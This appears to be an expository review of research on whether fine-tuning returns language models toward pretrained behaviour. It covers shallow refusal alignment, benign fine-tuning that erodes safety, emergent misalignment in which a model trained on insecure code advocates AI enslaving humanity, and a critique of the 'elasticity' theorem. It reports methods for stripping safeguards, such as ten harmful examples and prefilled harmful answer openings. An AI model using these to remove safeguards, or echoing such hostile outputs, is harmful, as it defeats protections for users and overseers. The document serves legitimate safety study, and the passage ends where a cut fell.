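# Whether fine-tuning returns language models toward their pretrained behaviour

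## How models are trained and retrained, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it at length on a huge body of general text, then turn it into an assistant through shorter stages of training. After release, other people often train the assistant again for their own purposes, such as writing code or summarising dialogues. This extra training can change more than they intended. For example, a model that used to refuse requests for malware may start to comply after training only on ordinary instructions. Drift is this kind of unintended change in a model's values or dispositions, and researchers disagree about its direction. The model may return toward how it behaved before it became an assistant, move in a direction set by the new data, or switch between the many characters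 it learned to imitate in the first stage.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts from a network with random parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), feeds it text from the web, code and scientific writing, and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives more probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues documents and, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, does not yet suit most practical uses. If the document is a list of exam questions, a likely continuation is another question, with no answer. A base model can still act as an assistant if the prompt sets up that role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request and let the model write the next reply.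 A base model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the prompt, which complicates any claim that a later model has returned to that behaviour.

Even small models are pretrained on trillions of tokens. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes about 28 days of training on 2.8 trillion tokens, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion. Some developers add a middle stage on better material before assistant training begins. For the open model family Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, of which about 1.1 billion were instruction data (*Olmo 3*, 2025). A base model of this kind has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, so it is not simply a model of the raw web.

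Post-training is everything the developer then does to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to a collection of prompts. The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and the developer reinforces those that people, or a model that predicts people's judgments, rate highly. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

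Index SLM had fewer than 100,000 supervised examples. The Olmo 3 recipe is much bigger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses it, counts 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, though *GAW-PO* (2026) implies about 260,000 pairs, since it describes 209,000 as 80% of the set. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, which is less than 1% of the total. Token counts understate reinforcement learning, where the model uses considerable computing power to generate its own practice material. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning was about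 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. When a third party fine-tunes a finished assistant, that assistant is the starting model and the result is a derivative model. Some papers also call the starting model "base", which can be confusing. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the term for Kimi K2.5, the company Moonshot's model, which the software company Cursor used to build its coding agent.

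Third parties' training runs differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of the safety behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes the further training of a Qwen model on about 100,000 agent transcripts averaging 45,000 tokens, or about 4.5 billion tokens in all. Cursor says on its *Composer* page that its own additional training accounts for 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5. The best-known experiments on drift are at the small end of this range, and a result from a few thousand examples may not hold for a run in which the later training uses more computing power than all the training before it.

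### Why post-training looks shallow

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, which suggests that it cannot add much. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. To test this, they trained a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

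The hypothesis has held up for style but not for reasoning, at least as first worded. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites later work in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. Cursor's team reports that both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose during Composer 2's reinforcement learning, which they take as a sign that training did more than reweight solutions the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) frames the dispute as one between elicitation, which makes behaviour the model can already reach more likely, and creation, which extends what it can reach. The paper argues that supervised and reinforcement learning can each do either.

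Vergara-Browne and colleagues rescue the hypothesis by giving it a precise form. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks of practical interest need only a short program with the model, but a very long one without it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any working program gives an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, where no model in the study had scored above 30% without help. The effect of post-training can also be measured this way. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best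 mathematics score. Afterwards, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of that drop may have occurred because the post-training data included material for the same test.

None of these measurements concerns values, and none shows which way further training would move a model. If a few kilobytes can turn a base model into a useful assistant, a few kilobytes may well turn the assistant into something else, but the hypothesis doesn't specify whether it would return to its pretrained behaviour or learn a new one.

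Work on refusals offers a more direct reason to expect a return to the base model's behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. At each token of the answer, they measured how much each chat model's next-token probabilities differed from its base model's. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

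The chat models' safety depended mostly on how their replies began. Both models began about 96% of their replies to harmful instructions with a stock refusal such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". When the researchers made the Llama-2 base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they made the chat model start with ten tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 51.5% of the time. They suggest that this happens because people who write training examples do not write refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, and because a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written otherwise.

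Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most. Six steps of training on 100 harmful pairs raised the Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. After the full run, Gemma's rate was 81.6%, close to its base model's 85.4%. Llama-2's was 88.9%, well above its base model's 68.6%, so a return to pretrained behaviour cannot fully explain the change in Llama-2.

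Standard methods still normally produce first-token safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as a known property of current models, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives it mathematically from base models' tendency to continue in the manner of the preceding text, which means that supervised and preference training barely alter the later positions. But developers can avoid it. Qi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2's chat model on 256 extra examples in which an answer starts harmfully and breaks off into a refusal, and the success rate of the ten-token trick fell from 51.5% to 2.9%. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as the standard form, and most of the advantage persisted between tokens 20 and 100.

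Even when a model's refusals look shallow in its output, its internal state can distinguish harmful text from harmless. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into half-finished harmful answers and read the model's internal state at that point. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly that state separated harmful text from harmless. All of this work is about refusals, which have an obvious place at the start of a reply. Honesty and political leaning have no such place, so first-token results for refusals are weak evidence about either.

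### Two observations that any view must explain

Much of the argument began with an observation about benign fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on data with no harmful content. Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over common instruction datasets (Alpaca and Dolly for both models, plus LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs text with images, for Llama-2). They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories and had GPT-4 score the answers. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst score.

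| Starting model | Dataset | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety fell in every case, though far less than after training on harmful examples. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further, but more passes over the data did not always do so. The drop was larger for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes without choosing between them: the model may forget its safety training, or data that reward helpfulness may work against harmlessness. Much of the later dispute is likewise about whether fine-tuning removes what the model learned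 earlier or adds a competing tendency.

The effect varies with the dataset and the model. In the 2024 experiments, training on a dialogue-summarising dataset raised Llama-2's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate barely changed, rising from 1.8% to 2.0% with the summarising dataset and to 2.9% with mathematics. Both models are now old, but any explanation of the effect of benign fine-tuning must account for why the same data can change one model's rate much more than another's.

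The other observation is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests. Each answer contained only code, with a security hole that was not pointed out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also sometimes answered harmless questions unrelated to code by recommending that AI enslave humanity, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a GPT-4o judge rated 20% of its answers misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker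 models.

In one control, models given similar training on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not the cause. In another, models were trained on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. These models did not become misaligned either, although the answers were identical and only the apparent intent behind them had changed. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intent, more than the content of its messages, causes the broader misalignment. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not give malicious answers unprompted, whereas the insecure-code models did so while still mostly refusing harmful requests.

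That contrast makes it hard to explain both observations with the same simple cause. Benign fine-tuning weakens the refusals that post-training added, which looks as if post-training were being undone. Fine-tuning on insecure code leaves most refusals in place and adds hostility. Betley and colleagues also ran the experiment on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has had no post-training. It replied to everything in code, so they posed their questions inside a small web application. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the post-trained version did under the same test. It did not do so after fine-tuning on secure code. They warn against trusting the exact figures, because an answer can be both insecure code and a hostile message. Still, the effect appears in a model that had no post-training, so the loss of post-training cannot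 be its whole cause.

### Three meanings of "going back to pretraining"

People describe both results as a model going back to pretraining, but they use the phrase for three different events. In the strictest sense, the fine-tuned model comes to match the base model's output distribution, meaning that it gives much the same answers to the same prompts, with similar frequencies. Reversion is movement toward that match, and establishing it requires running the base model for comparison. In a looser sense, the fine-tuned model draws on a persona from pretraining, which is a character, with traits and values, that a model can simulate. A base model can simulate many personas, but it produces most of them only when the text calls for them. Sometimes people mean only that the model has lost its most recent training, whatever that training taught.

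Suppose someone fine-tunes an assistant on a few hundred dialogues in the voice of a Victorian sea captain, and the resulting model answers even a question about income tax in that voice. The voice draws on sea stories in the pretraining data, but the base model would almost never answer a tax question that way, so the fine-tuning has not moved the model's outputs toward the base model's. The model has also kept its earlier post-training, since it still answers questions and refuses to help with fraud. If someone then fine-tunes it on office correspondence until the voice disappears, it behaves like the original assistant again and is no closer to the base model than it was at the start.

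People often treat evidence for one of these events as evidence for another. For example, the Alpaca result shows that Llama-2 lost some of its refusals, but its harmfulness rate of 16.1% was far below the 68.6% that the 2024 paper found for the base model. The result also covers only one trait, so it does not show whether the rest of the model's behaviour moved the same way.

The competing views are easier to state with these meanings apart:

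- Post-training is a thin layer that further training mostly undoes, so that values move toward those of the base model; some proponents explain this by elasticity, a claimed tendency of post-trained models to return to their pretraining distribution.
- The new data set the direction of change, and can carry a model to values that neither the base model nor the starting model had.
- Further training changes which of the characters learned in pretraining the model plays as its assistant, an idea that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model.

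Critics of the reversion claim sometimes say that fine-tuning gives a model "arbitrary new values". This could mean that the values are random, so that two runs on the same data produce different values and nobody can predict either. Or it could mean that a trainer can produce nearly any values by choosing the data, in which case repeated runs should agree. Betley and colleagues repeated their training of a post-trained Qwen model with five random seeds. After about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising on average in the insecure-code runs, while it levelled off or fell in the secure-code runs. For that dataset and model, at least, the direction of change depended on the data rather than on chance.

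## The view that further training pulls models back to pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the most developed argument for reversion. They argue that because pretraining uses far more data than post-training, further training mainly disturbs what post-training added, and the model tends to return to its pretraining distribution. They call this tendency elasticity and support it with a theorem and experiments on open models. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing.

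### Training as compression

The theory rests on the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. An efficient compression scheme gives short codes to likely strings and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, the token takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both reduce the average number of bits per token. A model that has learned a dataset well can therefore compress it well, and if it later compresses the same dataset badly, it has forgotten some of what it learned.

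Ji and colleagues simplify heavily to make a proof possible. They treat every token as a 0 or a 1, so each response in a dataset is a path from the root of a binary tree to a leaf. The weight of a leaf is the frequency of that response in the data, and the weight of any other node is the total weight of the leaves below it. Because no finite model can store the whole tree, they assume that a model captures only the top d layers, and that larger models capture more layers. They also assume that the model encodes these layers with Huffman coding, a standard method that gives the shortest codes to the most frequent items.

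When a model trains on several datasets, the theory treats it as learning a single combined tree. The weight p of each node is then an average over the datasets, in proportion to their sizes:

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

The compression rate γ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower rate means a better fit. The rate depends on how closely the combined tree matches the dataset's own tree. A dataset that supplies nearly all the text largely determines the combined tree, so the model compresses it almost as well as if it had trained on that dataset alone. For a dataset that supplies a tiny share, the model uses codes that suit other text.

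The formal definition of elasticity is narrower than the claim that fine-tuning in general tends to return models to their base behaviour. It involves a base model that is first aligned on one dataset, meaning post-trained toward behaviour that people want, and then trained on a second, much smaller dataset. Ji and colleagues call the second step inverse alignment if the result lies within a small distance of the base model. Elasticity exists if some simple procedure and some small dataset achieve this. The definition therefore requires only that a well-chosen dataset can bring the model back, and does not cover what an ordinary dataset would do, so support for the general claim has to come from the theorem. The definition also measures distance by compression rate, so two models that compress the same text equally well count as close even if they would answer a given question differently.

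### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, which stands for pretraining, a much smaller dataset D₂, which stands for alignment, and a still smaller dataset D₃, which stands for later fine-tuning. Two ratios matter: k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. Ji and colleagues assume that in each dataset the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. They name this assumption as the main limitation of the theory, since nobody has measured the true form. The theorem then relates the changes in the two (normalised) compression rates as l grows:

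dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, a small amount of new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 2 trillion tokens and aligns it on 20 million, so that k is 100,000. Someone then fine-tunes it on 200,000 tokens, which makes l equal to 0.01. If this increases the encoded length of the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token, and the constant factor is about one, the encoded length of the pretraining data changes by about a millionth of a bit per token. The total change is about 2 million bits for each dataset, but the pretraining data has 100,000 times as many tokens, so the change per token is that much smaller.

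Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the same force F acts on both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness. The part of the stretch goes to the change in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, here taken between the model's distribution and the dataset's:

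F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(model ‖ Dᵢ)

Pretraining is thus a very stiff spring and alignment a very soft one, and nearly all the stretching happens in the soft one.

This result concerns the sizes of the two changes. Whether the fit gets better or worse depends on their signs, and the 2024 version is inconsistent about what the signs mean. To compare datasets fairly, Ji and colleagues normalise the compression rate as log M − γ, where M is the number of leaves in the pruned tree. Since a low γ means good compression, a high normalised rate should also mean good compression, yet they write that a smaller normalised rate is better. In the theorem, both normalised rates rise as new data arrive, which means the fit improves according to the formula but worsens according to their explanation. A project page from Peking University, where the work was done, has a different formula and a different theorem.

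| Version | Normalised rate | Pretraining data | Alignment data | Implied change in fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 paper, by its formula | log M − γ | rate rises | rate rises | both improve |
| 2024 paper, by its explanation | smaller is better | rate rises | rate rises | both worsen |
| Project page | γ − log M | rate falls | rate rises | pretraining improves, alignment worsens |

The 2024 proof works from the formula and, taken literally, shows that new data improve the model's fit to both earlier datasets, especially the alignment data. Ji and colleagues conclude the reverse. The proof also contains an error. In finding the change for the pretraining data, it replaces the sum kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁ (x₁ and x₂ are the weights of a response in the two datasets). The dropped term matters even when k is large, because the answer is a difference between two nearly equal quantities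 and the term is as large as that difference. Restoring it flips the sign, so new data slightly worsen the fit to the pretraining data, as expected when unrelated text dilutes the mixture. The original set-up still doesn't yield the intended conclusion, because the fit to the alignment data improves as the new text dilutes the pretraining text that was crowding the alignment data out.

The project page repairs the theorem by changing its assumptions. The pretraining corpus now consists of three equal parts, with the alignment data resembling the second and the later fine-tuning data resembling the third. Under these assumptions, the later fine-tuning makes the model fit its pretraining corpus better and its alignment data worse, as the theory requires, and the factor of k remains. This happens because alignment tilted the mixture toward the second part of the corpus, and data resembling the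 third tilt it partway back.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions of elasticity. One, which they call resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. They trained three base models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B) for one pass over a dataset and saved a copy after each third of the data. The datasets were the Alpaca instructions; TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods; and BeaverTails, a set of conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Each saved copy then answered prompts it had not trained on. The researchers trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (the forward direction) and the later copy on the earlier copy's answers (the inverse direction). A lower training loss means the answers were easier for the model to fit.

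The widest comparison is between the first copy and the third. Each cell gives the inverse loss and then the forward loss.

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

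The inverse loss was lower here and in all 18 comparisons between neighbouring copies, or 27 out of 27 in total. The gaps range from 0.0002 (Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, second copy against third) to 0.0961 (Llama3-8B on Alpaca, same pair). This consistency is unlikely to be chance, but it could have causes other than a pull toward pretraining. The two directions use different target texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, the inverse loss would be lower without any such pull. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers would have removed this difference. A later copy has also already passed through the earlier copy's state, which may make going back easier. The test shows that a model returns easily to an earlier point in its fine-tuning, but none of the targets came from the base model, so this is at most indirect evidence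 about the point before fine-tuning began.

The other prediction, called rebound, is that the further alignment has moved a model from its pretrained state, the faster the model will go back when later training pushes the other way. Ji and colleagues tested this with the base versions of Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on two tasks where the trained behaviour has a clear opposite. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, the model was given the first two to eight tokens of a review and wrote the rest, and a classifier counted how many continuations were positive. On BeaverTails, a separate model scored the safety of its replies. The researchers first trained each base model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive (or safe) examples, then trained the resulting models on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative (or unsafe) examples.

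The scores of models with more positive training started higher, fell faster once negative training began, and ended lower. All the scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep part as rebound, which occurs while the model is far from its pretrained distribution, and the flat part as resistance, which occurs once it is close. They found the same pattern when they reversed the order on IMDb, with negative training before positive. They also found it when they used DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning in the second step, with the negative text as the preferred answer in each pair.

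The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen also showed elasticity on IMDb. The early fall was also steeper with more pretraining in copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Copies saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend on IMDb. If this holds for much larger models, pretraining them on more text will make their post-training easier to undo.

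These scaling results support the theory less strongly than they appear to. The theorem concerns the ratio between the changes in fit to the pretraining data and the alignment data, but the experiments measured only the fall in aligned behaviour. A larger pretraining corpus means a larger k, and by the formula in the proof, the change in fit to the alignment data for a given l shrinks roughly as 1/k. More pretraining should therefore make the aligned behaviour fall more slowly, even though the fit to the pretraining data would change less still. The rebound result is also hard to reconcile with the spring picture. A larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring and should stretch less under the same force, yet models with more positive training lost the trained behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues argue that more alignment takes the model further from its pretrained state, so the restoring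 force is stronger. That is a reasonable idea, but it describes a single spring already stretched, whereas the theory describes two springs of different stiffness sharing a load.

A simpler explanation of the scaling results is that larger and longer-trained models may learn any new dataset from fewer examples. They would then pick up the negative training faster, with or without a pull toward pretraining. Consistent with this, Ji and colleagues report that larger models responded more strongly to both positive and negative data. But this explanation doesn't easily account for the crossing of the curves, where models with more positive training end up below models with less. If a model were only learning the negative data from a higher starting point, it should approach the others from above. The crossing is the best evidence in the paper that prior alignment changes how a model responds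 to training in the opposite direction, and it has since prompted a more detailed theory of rebound.

### From the theorem to real training

The theorem describes a model that learns all its data at once, as a single mixture, but developers train models in sequence. If a developer reversed the order, aligning a model first and pretraining it afterwards on the same data, the mixture would be identical and the theory would predict an identical model. In fact, trillions of tokens of web text would erase most of the assistant behaviour. In the example above, the alignment data make up one token in 100,000 of the mixture, so a model that had learned the mixture would hardly behave as an assistant to begin with. With k at 100,000 and l at 0.01, the absolute change in the rate for the alignment data would also be tiny, something like a ten-millionth multiplied by a constant that depends on the assumed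 distribution. This mechanism is far too weak to explain the collapse in refusals that Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 after ten harmful examples.

A defender can reply that the dataset sizes in the theorem represent influence rather than token counts. Training in sequence gives later data, both the alignment data and the new data, much more influence than their share of the tokens. The pretraining corpus might still have the most influence, since a fine-tuned model keeps most of its knowledge of language and the world, and then the fit to alignment would still be the more fragile one. But the difference could be much smaller than the token counts imply. If its late position multiplied the influence of the alignment data by 10,000, k would fall from 100,000 to 10, and the fit to alignment would be only about ten times as fragile as the fit to pretraining. The theorem also requires l to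 be small, which it might not be, because the new data come even later. Nobody has measured these influences, so we can't use the ratio of token counts to predict how strongly a particular model will revert.

A second difficulty would remain even if the theorem described sequential training perfectly. A model can lose its fit to the alignment data faster than its fit to the pretraining data without moving closer to the base model. For example, an assistant fine-tuned to answer every question in rhyming couplets may lose much of its careful assistant manner and almost none of its knowledge of ordinary prose, as the theorem would predict. But the base model did not answer questions in couplets, so the fine-tuned model is now further from both the base model and the original assistant. In the spring analogy, both springs have stretched, one much more than the other.

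The repaired theorem is the best answer to this, because in that version the fit to the pretraining data improves while the fit to the alignment data worsens. But much of this result follows from the assumption that the new data resemble part of the pretraining corpus. Advocates of almost any view would accept that fine-tuning on more pretraining-like text makes a model more like its pretrained version. The assumption is defensible because pretraining corpora are so broad that they contain something like most fine-tuning sets, including medical questions, computer code and customer emails. It is least plausible for data designed to be unusual, such as a large set of answers in an invented style. Even where the assumption holds, the improvement is tiny. In the worked example, a loss of 0.1 bits per token on the alignment data would come with a gain of about a millionth of a bit on the pretraining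 data, which no behavioural test could detect.

Reversion concerns how a model answers prompts, so a better fit to the pretraining corpus also does not establish it. A model could compress web pages, code and books slightly better while its behaviour as an assistant changed in any direction.

The rebound experiments are also limited because the later data always opposed the earlier data. When a model trained on positive reviews is then trained on negative ones, its score should fall whether it is returning to the base model or learning to write negative reviews. A single score running from positive to negative can't separate the two. The experiments also don't show what happens when the new data are unrelated to the trained behaviour, which is the usual case for people who fine-tune a model for work. In some settings, the later dataset was too large to meet the conditions of either the definition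 or the theorem, with 2,000 negative examples following 1,000 positive ones.

The shape of the curves gives Ji and colleagues some support, because the decline would have no special reason to slow near the pretrained level if the models were only learning the new data. The reversed runs also show that the effect doesn't depend on some peculiarity of negative text. But learning curves commonly flatten as a model approaches its target, so the slowing is evidence for their view only if it happens at the base model's score and not at the score of the negative data. The runs with 100 negative examples after 10,000 positive ones are more persuasive, since so few examples could hardly teach the model much that is new. They make it likely that opposed training mostly brings back behaviour the base model already had. They don't settle whether neutral training does the same, and later experiments with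 benign training did not find elasticity.

### Which training examples cause the drift

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on harmless data and compared the results directly with the base model. Starting from elasticity, they ask whether some training examples cause more reversion than others. They sort examples by the size of their gradients. An example's gradient is the list of adjustments it would make to the model's parameters, and a large one usually means that the model's own answer would have been very different from the one in the dataset. They hypothesise that alignment had changed the model most on these examples, so training on them reverses the change.

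They fine-tuned the assistant versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the instruction dataset Dolly, which has 15,000 examples. Each run used 3,000 examples, which were either those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random sample. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests and ran the replies through a safety classifier. The attack success rate is the share of replies classified as unsafe. They also computed the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from the base model and from the starting model, where a lower figure means a closer match.

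| Model | Examples | Attack success rate | Divergence from base model | Divergence from starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
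| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. Safety fell most in the runs with large gradients, and those runs ended closest to the base model and furthest from the starting model. For Qwen, the run with large gradients diverged less from the base model than from its own starting model. These results are better evidence for reversion than the rebound curves, because the data were harmless, the models were finished assistants, and the comparison covers whole probability distributions rather than one score.

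However, the figures do not include the divergence between the untouched starting model and the base model, so they show only that some runs ended closer to the base model than others. The runs that stayed nearest the starting model were also the furthest from the base model, which suggests that all the runs moved toward the base model, but this is an extrapolation from three points per model. The Llama derivatives all remained far closer to the starting model than to the base model, including the one that gave unsafe replies to 15.1% of the requests. A model can evidently lose a fair amount of safety while keeping most of its post-trained behaviour.

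Bach and colleagues also looked for reversion in the parameters themselves. They took the difference between the base model's parameters and the starting model's as the direction of return, and tested whether large gradients point along it. Across all parameters, the match was close to zero, as it is for almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions. They therefore looked at the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most within a given part of the network. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, examples with large gradients scored 0.119 in one component of Qwen's last layer, against 0.104 for examples with moderate gradients. In Llama's last layer, the scores were 0.104 and 0.102 in one component and slightly negative in another, where both groups pointed slightly away from the base model. The middle layers showed no difference in either model.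 Bach and colleagues call this preliminary support, but it is weak even for that, because the differences between the groups are small and occur in different components in the two models, and ordinary examples point toward the base model nearly as much as the supposedly dangerous ones.

The length of the training answers suggests another explanation. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, the answers with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for moderate gradients and 201.7 for small ones. Many were classification tasks or questions with a brief factual answer. Modern assistants tend to write at length, so a two-word answer differs from what they would have written and produces a large gradient whatever its subject. Bach and colleagues describe these examples as format mismatches but still treat them as triggers of reversion. But training on short answers teaches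 a model to answer briefly. If the base model is also less wordy than the assistant, the fine-tuned model will come to resemble it in that respect, without any force pulling it back. It may also refuse less often, since refusals are fairly long and stereotyped.

Selecting examples by gradient size protects safety in longer training. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three assistants on Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn, and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages. With all the data, the rates were 36.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With a fifth of the data, chosen for moderate gradients, they were 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. Part of that drop came from using less data, since a random fifth gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%. Examples with small gradients preserved safety even better,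 but lowered task performance by one or two points. Task order also mattered. When Llama trained on medical questions before mathematics, the rate fell to 7.8% with random examples and 1.0% with moderate-gradient ones.

Two other remedies worked much less well. Limiting the size of each update, while keeping all the examples, only reduced Qwen's rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the content of the examples seems to matter more than the size of the updates. Penalising the model for diverging from its starting distribution gave 33.5%, and made almost no difference to Llama. If safety were lost mainly through a general return to the pretraining distribution, this penalty should have helped more, although a stronger one might have. A sharper test would use a dataset of answers that are much longer than an assistant's usual ones, in a style that base models rarely produce. These examples could also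 have large gradients, but reversion would predict movement toward the base model, while an explanation based on format would predict movement away from it.

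## The view that the new training data set the direction

If the new training data determines the direction of drift, fine-tuning one starting model on several datasets should move the resulting models in different directions, and some should acquire values that neither the starting model nor its base model had. If drift is instead reversion to the base model, the resulting models should all move in roughly the same direction, some further than others, because they share one base model.

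### Opinions learned from instruction data

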